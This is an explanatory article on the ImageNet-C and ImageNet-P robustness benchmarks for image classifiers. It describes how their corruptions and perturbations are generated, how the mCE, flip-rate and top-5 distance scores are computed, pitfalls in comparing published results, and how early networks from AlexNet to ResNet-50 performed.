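# ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P: Hendrycks and Dietterich's Benchmarks for Common Image Corruptions and Perturbations

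## What do ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P test, and how were their images made?

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P are two public sets of test images for image classifiers. Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University introduced them in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019. ImageNet-C consists of photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage, and measures how often a classifier gets them wrong. ImageNet-P consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, and measures how often the classifier's answer changes within a sequence.

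An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. For many years the standard source of examples was ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories. Most researchers use a smaller part of it that comes from a yearly contest, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This part has 1,000 categories (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training images, and 50,000 validation images, 50 per category, that networks do not see in training. The organisers typed category names into image search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each result showed the named object. When they later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

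Top-1 error is the share of images on which a classifier's first-choice label is wrong, and clean error is the top-1 error on the original validation images. Clean error is 43.5% for AlexNet, the network that won the contest in 2012, and 23.9% for ResNet-50, from the family of networks that won in 2015. The contest used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which is the share of images on which the right label is missing from the classifier's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human.

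These numbers measure performance on good photographs. ImageNet draws heavily on the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people tend to upload the best of several shots, as Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich pointed out in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016). When they artificially defocused the validation images and ran them through VGG-16, a strong network of the time, its top-5 accuracy dropped from 90.88% on sharp images to 60.97% under heavy defocus blur.

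### Three kinds of robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich separate three properties that people had often all called "robustness". In the formulas below, $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary test images. $\mathbb{P}$ denotes a probability and $\mathbb{E}$ an average.

Corruption robustness is average accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions, where a corruption is a visible degradation that leaves the correct label unchanged:

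$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy across corruptions. For one corruption $c$, such as fog, accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after $c$ is applied. Ideally, the average would weight each corruption by how common it is in the world. ImageNet-C approximates this with 15 equally weighted corruptions.

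Perturbation robustness concerns small changes, such as a shift of one pixel, drawn from a set $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\right]$$

The correct label $y$ does not appear inside the inner brackets. Perturbation robustness measures only whether the classifier's answer stays the same, so a useless classifier that labeled every picture a toucan would have perfect perturbation robustness.

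Adversarial robustness is accuracy in the worst case:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern that an attacker adds to the pixels, and $b$ is a small limit on its size. The attacker picks $\delta$ to make this particular classifier fail. (Read literally, the formula has the attacker use a single pattern for the whole test set. Attacks in practice usually look for a fresh pattern for each image, which is harder still to withstand.)

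A classifier's average-case and worst-case accuracy can be very different. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of images correctly after someone adds random noise of a certain strength, but for almost every image, a carefully chosen pattern no stronger than that noise would make the label wrong. Its average-case accuracy is 80%, and its worst-case accuracy is close to zero. The worst case matters if someone is attacking the classifier, but the average case is more relevant to corruptions such as fog, which aren't chosen to fool it.

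An average-case test can use the same saved images for every classifier, while a worst-case test needs a new search for the worst images for each one. The worst-case result therefore depends on how good the search is. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new attacks often quickly defeated new defences against adversarial images.

### Why they wanted a fixed test

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the benchmarks partly for safety. They wanted to know which classifiers would be preferable where mistakes are dangerous and cameras will sooner or later have to work in snow, in darkness or with a dirty lens. They also followed the example of speech recognition researchers, who had long tested their systems on shared recordings with added background noise. Those researchers paid more attention to street noise, chatter and wind than to sounds an attacker might design, because ordinary noise is everywhere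 and still causes errors.

Work on images had no such common benchmark. Each team chose its own corruptions and how strong to make them, which allowed what Hendrycks and Dietterich call "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". A team that can choose the corruptions after seeing the results can probably find a few on which its method does well.

Testing many kinds of corruption also mattered, because robustness to one had turned out to be a poor guide to robustness to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite Geirhos and colleagues, who had compared networks with people on noisy and distorted images and found that training on specific corruptions did not generalise. They also cite the blur study by Vasiljevic and colleagues as evidence that training on one type of blur is not enough to handle the others, but its results are more mixed. A little extra training on a mix of sharp and defocused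 images raised VGG-16's top-5 accuracy on images with camera shake from 69.02% to 80.78%, but lowered it on images with horizontal motion blur from 83.32% to 80.66%. Extra training on camera shake helped with both defocus and motion blur. A test with only one or two kinds of blur could therefore have suggested either that gains carry over to other blurs or that they do not.

### The fifteen corruptions

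ImageNet-C has four families of corruption: noise, blur, weather and digital. Each corruption comes in five severities, since fog, for example, can be light or thick. The table lists what each corruption imitates, according to Hendrycks and Dietterich, and how the code produces it. The settings come from YAMLE, an open-source package with a copy of the released code adapted to accept images of different sizes. YAMLE also has its own version of motion blur, so its motion-blur and snow images in particular may not match the originals pixel for pixel. Where a row has five numbers, they are for severities 1 to 5 in order. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

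| Corruption | What it imitates | What the code does to a full-size image |
|---|---|---|
| **Noise** | | |
| Gaussian noise | Low light | Adds random values with standard deviation 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Shot noise | Electronic noise due to light arriving in discrete units | Replaces each value with a random count, scaled so that brightness 1 averages 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 units |
| Impulse noise | Bit errors | Sets 3, 6, 9, 17, 27% of colour values to the minimum or maximum |
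| **Blur** | | |
| Defocus blur | A picture out of focus | Spreads each pixel over a disk of radius 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Frosted glass blur | A view through frosted glass | Blurs slightly, swaps nearby pixels at random, blurs again |
| Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | Smears the image along a line at a random angle |
| Zoom blur | A camera moving rapidly towards the object | Averages the image with enlarged copies, from about 10% larger at severity 1 to 30% at severity 5 |
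| **Weather** | | |
| Snow | Falling snow | Pales the image and adds streaks of white |
| Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | Mixes in part of a picture of frost, at weight 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75 |
| Fog | Fog | Adds a random cloud pattern |
| Brightness | Changing daylight | Raises brightness by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| **Digital** | | |
| Contrast | Lighting conditions and the object's colour | Multiplies differences from the average colour by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
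| Elastic transformation | Stretching or squeezing of small regions | Skews the image, then moves pixels by smoothed random amounts |
| Pixelation | Enlargement of a low-resolution image | Shrinks the sides to 60, 50, 40, 30, 25% and enlarges them again |
| JPEG compression | Heavy file compression | Saves at quality 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 and reopens |

To add Gaussian noise, the code divides the pixel values by 255 to scale them to 0–1, then adds a separate random number from a bell curve to every colour value in the image. It sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. At severity 1 the typical change is 0.08, or about 20 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. At severity 5 it is 0.38, or about 97 levels, and nearly a fifth of mid-grey values end up at 0 or 1, losing all their original information.

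For contrast, the code finds the average value of each colour channel and pulls every pixel towards it:

$$x' = (x-\bar{x})\,k+\bar{x}$$

In a channel that averages 0.5, two pixels at 0.2 and 0.8 move to 0.38 and 0.62 when $k=0.4$. At the harshest setting, $k=0.05$, they move to 0.485 and 0.515, about eight brightness levels apart. All five settings lower the contrast, although Hendrycks and Dietterich mention that real contrast can be high or low.

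Fog takes more steps. A procedure called the diamond-square algorithm builds a random cloud map $h$: it repeatedly fills in the midpoints of a grid with the average of their neighbours plus a random nudge, and the nudges shrink as the grid gets finer. The code then combines the map with the photograph:

$$x' = (x+a\,h)\,\frac{m}{m+a}$$

Here $m$ is the brightest value in the photograph, and $a$ is 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 3 for severities 1 to 5. If $m$ is 1, the photograph's contribution falls from 40% at severity 1 to 25% at severity 5, and cloud makes up the rest. Severities 3 and 4 have the same $a$, but the nudges shrink more slowly at severity 4, which makes the fog rougher and patchier.

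To apply JPEG compression, the code saves the picture as a low-quality JPEG file and opens it again, which leaves blocky artefacts. The mildest setting, quality 25, is far below what a camera or website would normally use, and the harshest is 7.

Fifteen corruptions at five severities make 75 versions of the 50,000 validation images, or 3,750,000 images. Where possible, the random element differs from image to image, so no two photographs have the same fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every image has slight compression in addition to its main corruption. In the notes to the public repository, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks (2018) strongly recommends using these saved files instead of rerunning the code, since new random draws would give each laboratory a slightly different test. TensorFlow,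 Google's machine-learning software, has a rebuilt version of the dataset that fixes the random draws for the same reason.

### The rule about training

ImageNet-C is for testing only. Hendrycks and Dietterich want to know how a classifier handles corruptions that are new to it, as a person handles a new Instagram filter without practice. Researchers may train on ImageNet and any other data. They may also use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images. The alterations must be either standard ones, such as cropping and mirroring, or distortions that aren't in the test, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and require anyone who does so to declare it.

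The release includes four extra corruptions, one per family, for researchers to tune their methods on. Speckle noise is stronger where the image is brighter. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes the colours stronger or weaker.

An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates what can happen without the rule against training on the test corruptions. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) started with 31 corruptions and a small network trained on clean digits. When they trained it further on 30 of the corruptions and tested it on the one left out, accuracy rose on average from 90.4% to only 91.7%. When they trained it on all 31, mean accuracy rose to 98.0%, and nearly all of that gain came from training on the corruptions used in the test.

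The rule bans training on particular corruptions, but a different alteration may look very much like one of them. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) argues that augmentations that merely resemble a test corruption can raise the score significantly, and reports a small experiment in which the test included motion blur but none of the training schemes did. Uniform noise, which Hendrycks and Dietterich expressly permit, is fairly similar to Gaussian noise. The rule is even harder to apply to later models, whose huge training sets already contain blurred, foggy and compressed pictures.

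### How ImageNet-P differs

ImageNet-P starts from the same validation images but turns each one into sequences of more than 30 frames. To limit the dataset's size, Hendrycks and Dietterich used only ten perturbations: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation (a sideways shift), rotation, tilt (a slight turn in three dimensions) and scale. With 50,000 images, the dataset still has more than 15 million frames, stored as MP4 videos.

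In eight of ImageNet-P's ten perturbation types, each frame is a slight alteration of the one before. A translation sequence, for example, shows the photograph sliding from right to left one pixel at a time. A person would give every frame the same label. These sequences are scored by comparing the classifier's answer on each frame with its answer on the previous one.

In the two noise perturbations, by contrast, the first frame is the clean photograph, and every later frame is that photograph with its own faint noise. The later frames have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean frame rather than with the frame before it. This choice affects how many changes are counted. If a classifier labels four frames toucan, toucan, pelican, pelican, its answer changes in one of the three comparisons between consecutive frames, but differs from its answer for the first frame in two of three.

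Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that erratic predictions undermine users' trust and can disrupt methods, such as style transfer, that adjust an image step by step according to a network's response. ImageNet-P has its own validation perturbations (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and shear). As networks improve, researchers can make the test harder by comparing frames two steps apart or using sequences with stronger noise. On both benchmarks, the published scores are the raw figures divided by AlexNet's.

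### Smaller versions and the 2018 draft

Running a network on 3.75 million images takes a lot of computing, so there are smaller editions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The data release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), has one file per corruption, which holds the 10,000 test images at all five severities, in order from 1 to 5. The 15 main corruptions add up to 750,000 images. CIFAR-100-C does the same for a set with 100 classes. Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 of the ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, and there are matching editions of ImageNet-P. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made a 64-pixel edition of the full ImageNet-C and one sized for the Inception family of networks.

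The smaller editions are also milder, as the settings in YAMLE show:

| Setting, severity 1 to 5 | Full-size | 64 × 64 | 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.08 to 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Contrast, multiplier | 0.4 to 0.05 | 0.4 to 0.05 | 0.75 to 0.15 |
| JPEG quality | 25 to 7 | 65 to 25 | 80 to 40 |
| Pixelation, sides shrink to | 60% to 25% | 90% to 50% | 95% to 65% |

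"Severity 5" means different things in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, whose images are 32 pixels wide, would fall between severities 1 and 2 in ImageNet-C, and its harshest JPEG setting is gentler than ImageNet-C's mildest. However, small images have less detail to lose, so equal settings would not make the two benchmarks equally difficult.

In July 2018, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in their first draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, that tests on 32-by-32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. An early version of the notes to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* had a softer warning, that gains on CIFAR-10-C might be much less indicative of gains on ImageNet-C. Later notes recommend CIFAR-10-C for quick experiments and omit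 the warning, but it is probably still worth keeping in mind when a paper reports only CIFAR-10-C results.

The draft's second dataset was Icons-50 rather than ImageNet-P. Icons-50 is a collection of icons for testing whether classifiers recognise familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, or new members of a known class, such as an animal species absent from the training data. The draft also had a stricter training rule, which barred researchers from training on any of the 75 test corruptions, but it let them train on the extra four.

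Other teams adapted ImageNet-C's method to other tasks. For MNIST-C, a test set of handwritten digits, Mu and Gilmer narrowed a list of 31 corruptions to 15. They adapted seven from ImageNet-C and added others that suit digits better, such as zigzag lines across the image. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) took on the harder task of finding the objects in a scene as well as naming them. They rewrote ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions to work on images of any size and applied them to two general image collections and one of street scenes. They kept ImageNet-C's four validation corruptions and banned training with the 15 test corruptions.

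## How are the scores calculated, and what can they hide?

Hendrycks and Dietterich score every classifier against AlexNet. A score of 100 means the classifier did as badly as AlexNet, and lower scores are better.

### Corruption Error and mCE

For a classifier $f$, let $\bar{E}_c(f)$ be its top-1 error on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities. Its Corruption Error (CE) on that corruption is this average divided by AlexNet's:

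$$\text{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\bar{E}_c(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions:

$$\text{mCE}(f)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c(f)$$

Papers usually multiply both by 100. On JPEG compression, for example, AlexNet's error averages 60.7% over the five severities, and ResNet-50 has a Corruption Error of 77. ResNet-50's average error is therefore about 0.77 × 60.7%, or 46.7%.

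Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are much harder than others. Fog obscures objects more than extra brightness does, and AlexNet's average error is 81.9% on fog but 56.5% on brightness. After the division, AlexNet scores 100 on both. They add that "any baseline will do". Even an imaginary baseline that got every image wrong would work, because dividing by 100% changes nothing and the mCE would be the average error.

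mCE measures a classifier's error relative to AlexNet's, which averages 78.9% over the 15 corruptions. A classifier with exactly half of AlexNet's error on each corruption would have an mCE of 50 but mislabel about 39% of the images, not half. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 corresponds to an average error of about 61%.

### Relative mCE

A classifier may do well on corrupted images simply because it does well on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measure how far corruption raises a classifier's error above its clean error, $E_{\text{clean}}(f)$:

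$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f)=\frac{\bar{E}_c(f)-E_{\text{clean}}(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet})-E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The Relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. The original paper writes the formula with sums over the five severities instead of averages, and without brackets around the subtractions, so it could be read as subtracting clean error only once from the five-severity total. The JPEG figures show that clean error is subtracted at every severity. ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% on clean images to 46.7% on JPEG-compressed ones, or 22.8 points, and AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to 60.7%, or 17.2 points. Dividing 22.8 by 17.2 gives 133%, which matches the published 132% after allowing for rounding. Subtracting clean error once from each total would give 81%. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and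 colleagues, 2023) prints the formula with the brackets.

The table lists AlexNet's reference errors and ResNet-50's scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich published everything except AlexNet's rise, ResNet-50's error and the averages of AlexNet's columns, which can be calculated from their figures.

| Corruption | AlexNet error, % | AlexNet rise above clean, points | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error, % (approx.) | ResNet-50 Relative CE |
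|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 45.1 | 80 | 71 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 45.9 | 82 | 73 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 48.8 | 83 | 77 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 38.5 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 39.1 | 89 | 74 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 35.1 | 78 | 61 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 36.3 | 80 | 64 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 43.2 | 78 | 68 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 39.2 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
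| Fog | 81.9 | 38.4 | 66 | 54 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 13.0 | 57 | 32 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 41.8 | 71 | 61 | 89 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 21.1 | 85 | 55 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 28.3 | 77 | 55 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 17.2 | 77 | 47 | 132 |
| Average | 78.9 | 35.4 | 76.7 | 61 | 105.0 |

On JPEG compression, ResNet-50 mislabels fewer of the compressed images than AlexNet (a corruption error of 77) but loses more accuracy to the compression (a relative corruption error of 132), partly because it had more accuracy to lose. A classifier that guesses at random among the 1,000 categories is wrong on 99.9% of images, clean or corrupted, so its Relative mCE is about 0, which looks perfect. A Relative mCE therefore means little without the clean error.

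### What the division does to the average

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes some mistakes count for more than others. One percentage point of error adds 1.8 points to the Corruption Error for brightness, where AlexNet's error is 56.5%, but only 1.1 points for impulse noise, where it is 92.3%. Suppose classifiers A and B tie on 13 of the 15 corruptions, but A's error is 5 percentage points lower on brightness and 7 points higher on impulse noise. A makes more mistakes overall but has the better mCE.

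So the choice of baseline can affect which classifier ranks higher, even though any baseline gives a usable scale. This probably matters only when scores are close. For the seven networks in the original results table, average errors calculated from the published figures give the same ranking as mCE.

Relative scores weight the corruptions more unevenly, because they divide by the rise in AlexNet's error, which is sometimes small. That rise is 13.0 points on brightness and 48.8 on impulse noise, so a percentage point counts almost four times as much on brightness. SqueezeNet, a small network with roughly AlexNet's clean error, has a Relative Corruption Error of 229 on JPEG compression. The score is that high partly because SqueezeNet's error there is about 81%, against AlexNet's 60.7%, and partly because AlexNet's error rose by only 17.2 points. This one corruption raises SqueezeNet's Relative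 mCE from about 110 to 118.

Any average can also hide a loss on one corruption behind gains on others. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on images altered to fool it, a method called adversarial training. Its average accuracy across corruptions was higher than an ordinary network's, but at the harshest contrast setting it scored 55.3% and the ordinary network scored 85.7%. In their repository notes, Hendrycks and Dietterich advise readers to check each paper's results on all 15 corruptions, because some methods help on some corruptions and hurt on others.

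### Flip Rate and mFR

For ImageNet-P, the basic measurement is the Flip Probability, the share of comparisons between frames in which the classifier's first-choice label changes. Take $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each. For every frame after the first, let $b_{i,j}$ be 1 if the label on frame $j$ of sequence $i$ differs from the label on the frame before it (or on the clean first frame, for noise), and 0 if the two match. The Flip Probability of classifier $f$ on perturbation $p$ is then

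$$\text{FP}_p(f)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}b_{i,j}}{m(n-1)}$$

The denominator, $m(n-1)$, is the number of comparisons.

A model's Flip Rate is its Flip Probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean Flip Rate (mFR) is the average over the ten perturbations. On scale sequences, in which the picture gradually changes size, ResNet-18's predicted label changes in 15.6% of comparisons, or about once every six frames. AlexNet's changes in 23.53%, so ResNet-18's Flip Rate is 66%.

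Dividing by AlexNet's Flip Probability also gives the perturbations unequal weights. That probability ranges from 4.89% on brightness to 30.06% on shot noise, so a percentage point counts about six times as much on brightness as on shot noise. The division also makes it hard to see how often labels change. ResNet-50's mFR of 58.0 means that the label changed in about 8% of comparisons, against 14% for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not define a relative version of mFR because they found no natural way to do so.

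A change from a wrong label to the right one counts as a flip, just as the reverse does. For the eight perturbations scored by comparing neighbouring frames, a classifier that switches to a wrong label at the second frame and keeps it to the end has only one flip in 30 or more comparisons.

A low mFR can hide poor accuracy. A classifier that labels every image a toucan has a perfect mFR of 0, although it is wrong on 99.9% of ImageNet's validation images. Real networks show a milder version of this problem. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) tested four networks on CIFAR-10-P, the small-image version of ImageNet-P. Adversarial training cut the networks' average Flip Probability from 4.3% to 2.2% but raised their average clean error from 5.4% to 17.3%.

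### Top-5 Distance

Some applications show users a short list of guesses, and a list that keeps reshuffling is a nuisance even if the first guess stays put. Top-5 Distance measures this reshuffling. Let $\sigma(i)$ be the rank that the label now in place $i$ had in the previous frame (or in the clean frame, for noise). Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula for the distance between the two rankings simplifies to

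$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|\,i-\min\{\sigma(i),6\}\,\right|$$

In words, $d$ counts how many places each label in the current top five has moved, ignoring any movement below sixth place. Hendrycks and Dietterich work through several small cases:

| Change in the ranking | Distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The fifth and sixth labels swap | 1 |
| The fifth label drops to seventh, and the two below it move up | 1 |
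| The first and second labels swap | 2 |
| The third label moves to first, and the two above it move down | 4 |
| The first label drops to the bottom, and all the others move up | 5 |
| The top five reverse their order | 12 |

Swapping the first two labels counts as 2 because each moves one place. When all five reverse, they move 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 places, for a total of 12. A label that drops from fifth place to seventh counts no more than one that drops to sixth, since a user who sees only five guesses would not notice the difference.

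The Top-5 Distance for one perturbation is a network's average $d$ over all comparisons, divided by AlexNet's average. The mean Top-5 Distance (mT5D) is the mean over the ten perturbations. On scale sequences, ResNet-18 averages 3.6 and AlexNet 4.48, which gives ResNet-18 a Top-5 Distance of 80%. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared rankings instead of predicted probabilities because some networks' confidence is much less reliable than others'. Like mFR, mT5D does not depend on whether the labels are right.

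### Why published scores may not be comparable

Two papers can both report an mCE on ImageNet-C without having run the same test. The official images are JPEG files, but some teams run the corruption code themselves and pass the results straight to the network without saving them as JPEGs. The difference is barely visible to people but can greatly change a network's accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports results for an Inception v3 network trained on noisy images. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, it labelled 57% of images correctly when the noise was generated in memory, but only 10% on the official files.

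Compression can also change how much a training method seems to help. Over all five severities of Gaussian noise, training on noisy images raised Inception v3's accuracy by 27 points (from 40.3% to 67.5%) when the noise was added in memory, but by less than 4 points (from 36.6% to 40.3%) on the official compressed files.

Later teams have handled this differently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the in-memory and saved versions of a corruption as separate tests. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) reports two scores. "Original mCE" uses the official files and divides by AlexNet's errors. "mCE" covers only 12 corruptions, without the extra compression, and divides by the errors of the team's own ordinary ResNet-50. That ResNet-50 scores 75.3 on "Original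 mCE" and, by definition, 100 on "mCE".

In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) took their AlexNet reference errors from another team and warned that slightly different versions of the test were in use. They also reported the plain average error beside mCE, a sensible precaution because the average does not depend on AlexNet figures.

The mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50 varies by more than five points across three papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.7 for theirs, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 80.6 for a copy they trained from scratch, and Lopes and colleagues measured 75.3 for the one they trained. The first two networks have the same clean error, 23.9%, and perform almost equally on noise. But the second has a Corruption Error of 75 on fog, against 66 for the first, and 79 on contrast, against 71. Differences in training may account for the gap.

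That range is wide enough to distort comparisons between methods. The leaderboard in Hendrycks and Dietterich's repository lists 74.3 for Patch Uniform, a method that adds noise to part of each training image, and 76.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50, an apparent improvement of 2.4 points. But the 74.3 comes from the *AugMix* experiments, where the ordinary network scored 80.6, so the improvement was 6.3 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention the higher baseline in a note under the table.

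Papers usually report CIFAR-10-C results as plain average error, without dividing by AlexNet's error. Hendrycks and colleagues do this, as do Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*. The 2021 paper's summary lists an error of 8.5% on CIFAR-10-C next to an mCE of 22.0% on ImageNet-C. These percentages are not directly comparable, because mCE is measured relative to AlexNet. An mCE of 22.0% corresponds to an average error of roughly 17% if the gains over AlexNet are spread evenly. Some papers, however, do normalize CIFAR-10-C errors. Lopes and colleagues divide them by the errors of their own baseline network, and Fischer and Alemi divide them by the errors of another team's baseline.

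Many papers also use only severity 5, especially those on test-time adaptation, in which a network adjusts itself to the unlabelled test images. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Errors at severity 5 are normally higher than the average over all five levels, so these results can look worse than those of papers that follow the original procedure. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods that steer a model's internal representations of images, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C on the grounds that such heavy corruption often hides the object completely.

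## Which networks were robust in the first tests?

Hendrycks and Dietterich first tested seven networks from 2012 to 2016, all trained only on ordinary ImageNet images. VGG-11 and VGG-19 are plain stacks of 11 and 19 layers. One version of VGG-19 adds batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers and makes training steadier. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have 18 and 50 layers, with shortcuts that carry signals past some of them. Lower numbers are better in every column.

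| Network | Clean error, % | mCE | Relative mCE | mFR | mT5D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 | 112.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
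| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 | 78.3 |

ResNet-50 has the best figure in every column except Relative mCE, where AlexNet, the oldest network, comes first.

### Had robustness improved since AlexNet?

mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, while Relative mCE rose from 100 to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich inferred that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images, and that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". They called the supposedly superhuman classifiers "decidedly subhuman", although they did not test people on ImageNet-C.

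Whether robustness had changed depends on how one measures the damage. The next table shows accuracy averaged over all 15 corruptions and five severities. These averages are calculated from Hendrycks and Dietterich's published figures, but they did not report them.

| Network | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy on corrupted images, % | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
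| AlexNet | 56.5 | 21 | 35 | 37% |
| SqueezeNet | 58.2 | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 26 | 43 | 38% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 30 | 43 | 41% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 35 | 39 | 48% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 33 | 37 | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39 | 37 | 51% |

Accuracy on corrupted images nearly doubled, from about 21% with AlexNet to 39% with ResNet-50. ResNet-50 lost slightly more points than AlexNet, but it kept about half of its clean accuracy, while AlexNet kept little more than a third. Robustness therefore "barely changed" only when measured by points lost, as in Relative mCE, rather than by the share of clean accuracy kept.

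*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* reports similar results on a wider set of 38 corruptions. AlexNet's accuracy averaged 21.6% on these corruptions, and ResNet-50's averaged 41.6%. Both were about 35 percentage points less accurate than on clean images, but AlexNet kept 38% of its clean accuracy while ResNet-50 kept 55%.

Both measures are biased. Counting lost accuracy points favors weak networks, as the JPEG scores showed, and under impulse noise AlexNet was already down to about 8% accuracy, so it had little left to lose. Measuring the share of accuracy kept favors accurate networks. If fog lowered every network's accuracy by exactly 20 points, the most accurate one would keep the largest share without being any better at recognizing images in fog.

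Object detectors show both patterns. Michaelis and colleagues tested a detector called Faster R-CNN with several backbones, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image. With the strongest backbone, its score rose from 36.3 to 41.3 on clean images and from 18.2 to 23.4 on corrupted ones. Corruption still lowered the score by about 18 points, but the detector kept 57% of its clean score, up from 50%. Detectors with the original backbone and more sophisticated later stages also scored higher on clean images but still kept only about 50%. Michaelis and colleagues concluded that robustness depends mainly on how well the backbone encodes the image. The step from AlexNet to ResNet-50 resembles the change of backbone, so it seems fair to call that step an improvement.

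Hendrycks and Dietterich also observed that networks with similar clean error had fairly similar corruption errors. Their table has a clear exception, which shows that a network's design mattered as well as its accuracy. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are less than a percentage point apart in clean error, but their mCEs are 93.5 and 84.7, and their Corruption Errors on pixelation are 107 and 80. ResNet-18 also has a lower mCE than VGG-19, which is more accurate on clean images.

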